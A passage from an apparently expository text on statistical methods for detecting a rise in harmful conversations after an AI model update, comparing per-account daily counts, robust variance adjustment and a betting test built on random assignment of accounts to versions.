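The simplest remedy is to count each harmed or harmful account at most once a day. A script that would have added 200 to the count then adds one. The expected count falls only from 100 to about 80, so detecting a doubling takes about a quarter longer. But the count doesn't rise if an update causes more harm to the same people. The method also fails if one person controls many accounts, or if a company's single account serves thousands of people.

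Counting users doesn't make them independent, either. When a harmful prompt spreads online, hundreds of people may use it on the same day.

#### Robust variance

Another remedy is to estimate the variance from past daily counts and adjust the test to match. Here the variance is 41 times the Poisson value, so dividing the LLR by 41 would bring false alarms closer to the intended level, but detecting a doubling would take about 4.6 days instead of 2.7 hours.

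The variance estimate may be unreliable. A 30-day baseline would contain three scripts on average, but it has a 5% chance of containing none, in which case the operator would badly underestimate the variance. This method suits many small clusters better than a few large ones.

#### Betting on the assignment

Random assignment allows a betting test that remains valid even when users influence one another. Suppose the operator assigns each account to the old or new version by a fair coin toss. Whenever an account has its first harmful conversation, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 4/3 if the account is on the new version and by 2/3 if it is on the old one. If the version makes no difference, each outcome is equally likely and the average factor is 1.

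A coin toss assigns each account to a version, so the bet is fair even when the events are dependent. A harmful prompt may spread to a thousand accounts, but if the versions behave identically, each of those accounts is equally likely to be on either one. The gambler's wealth is therefore an e-process, and a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. With 80 harmed accounts a day before the update and half the accounts on each version, the test detects a doubling of the harm rate on the new version in about 11 hours.

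The null hypothesis here is that the new version has no effect, including on how much people use it. If the new version is faster and people have more conversations as a result, the test may signal even though each conversation is as safe as before. Without random assignment, the operator again has to set fair odds for dependent conversations, the problem that Xie's proposal does not solve.
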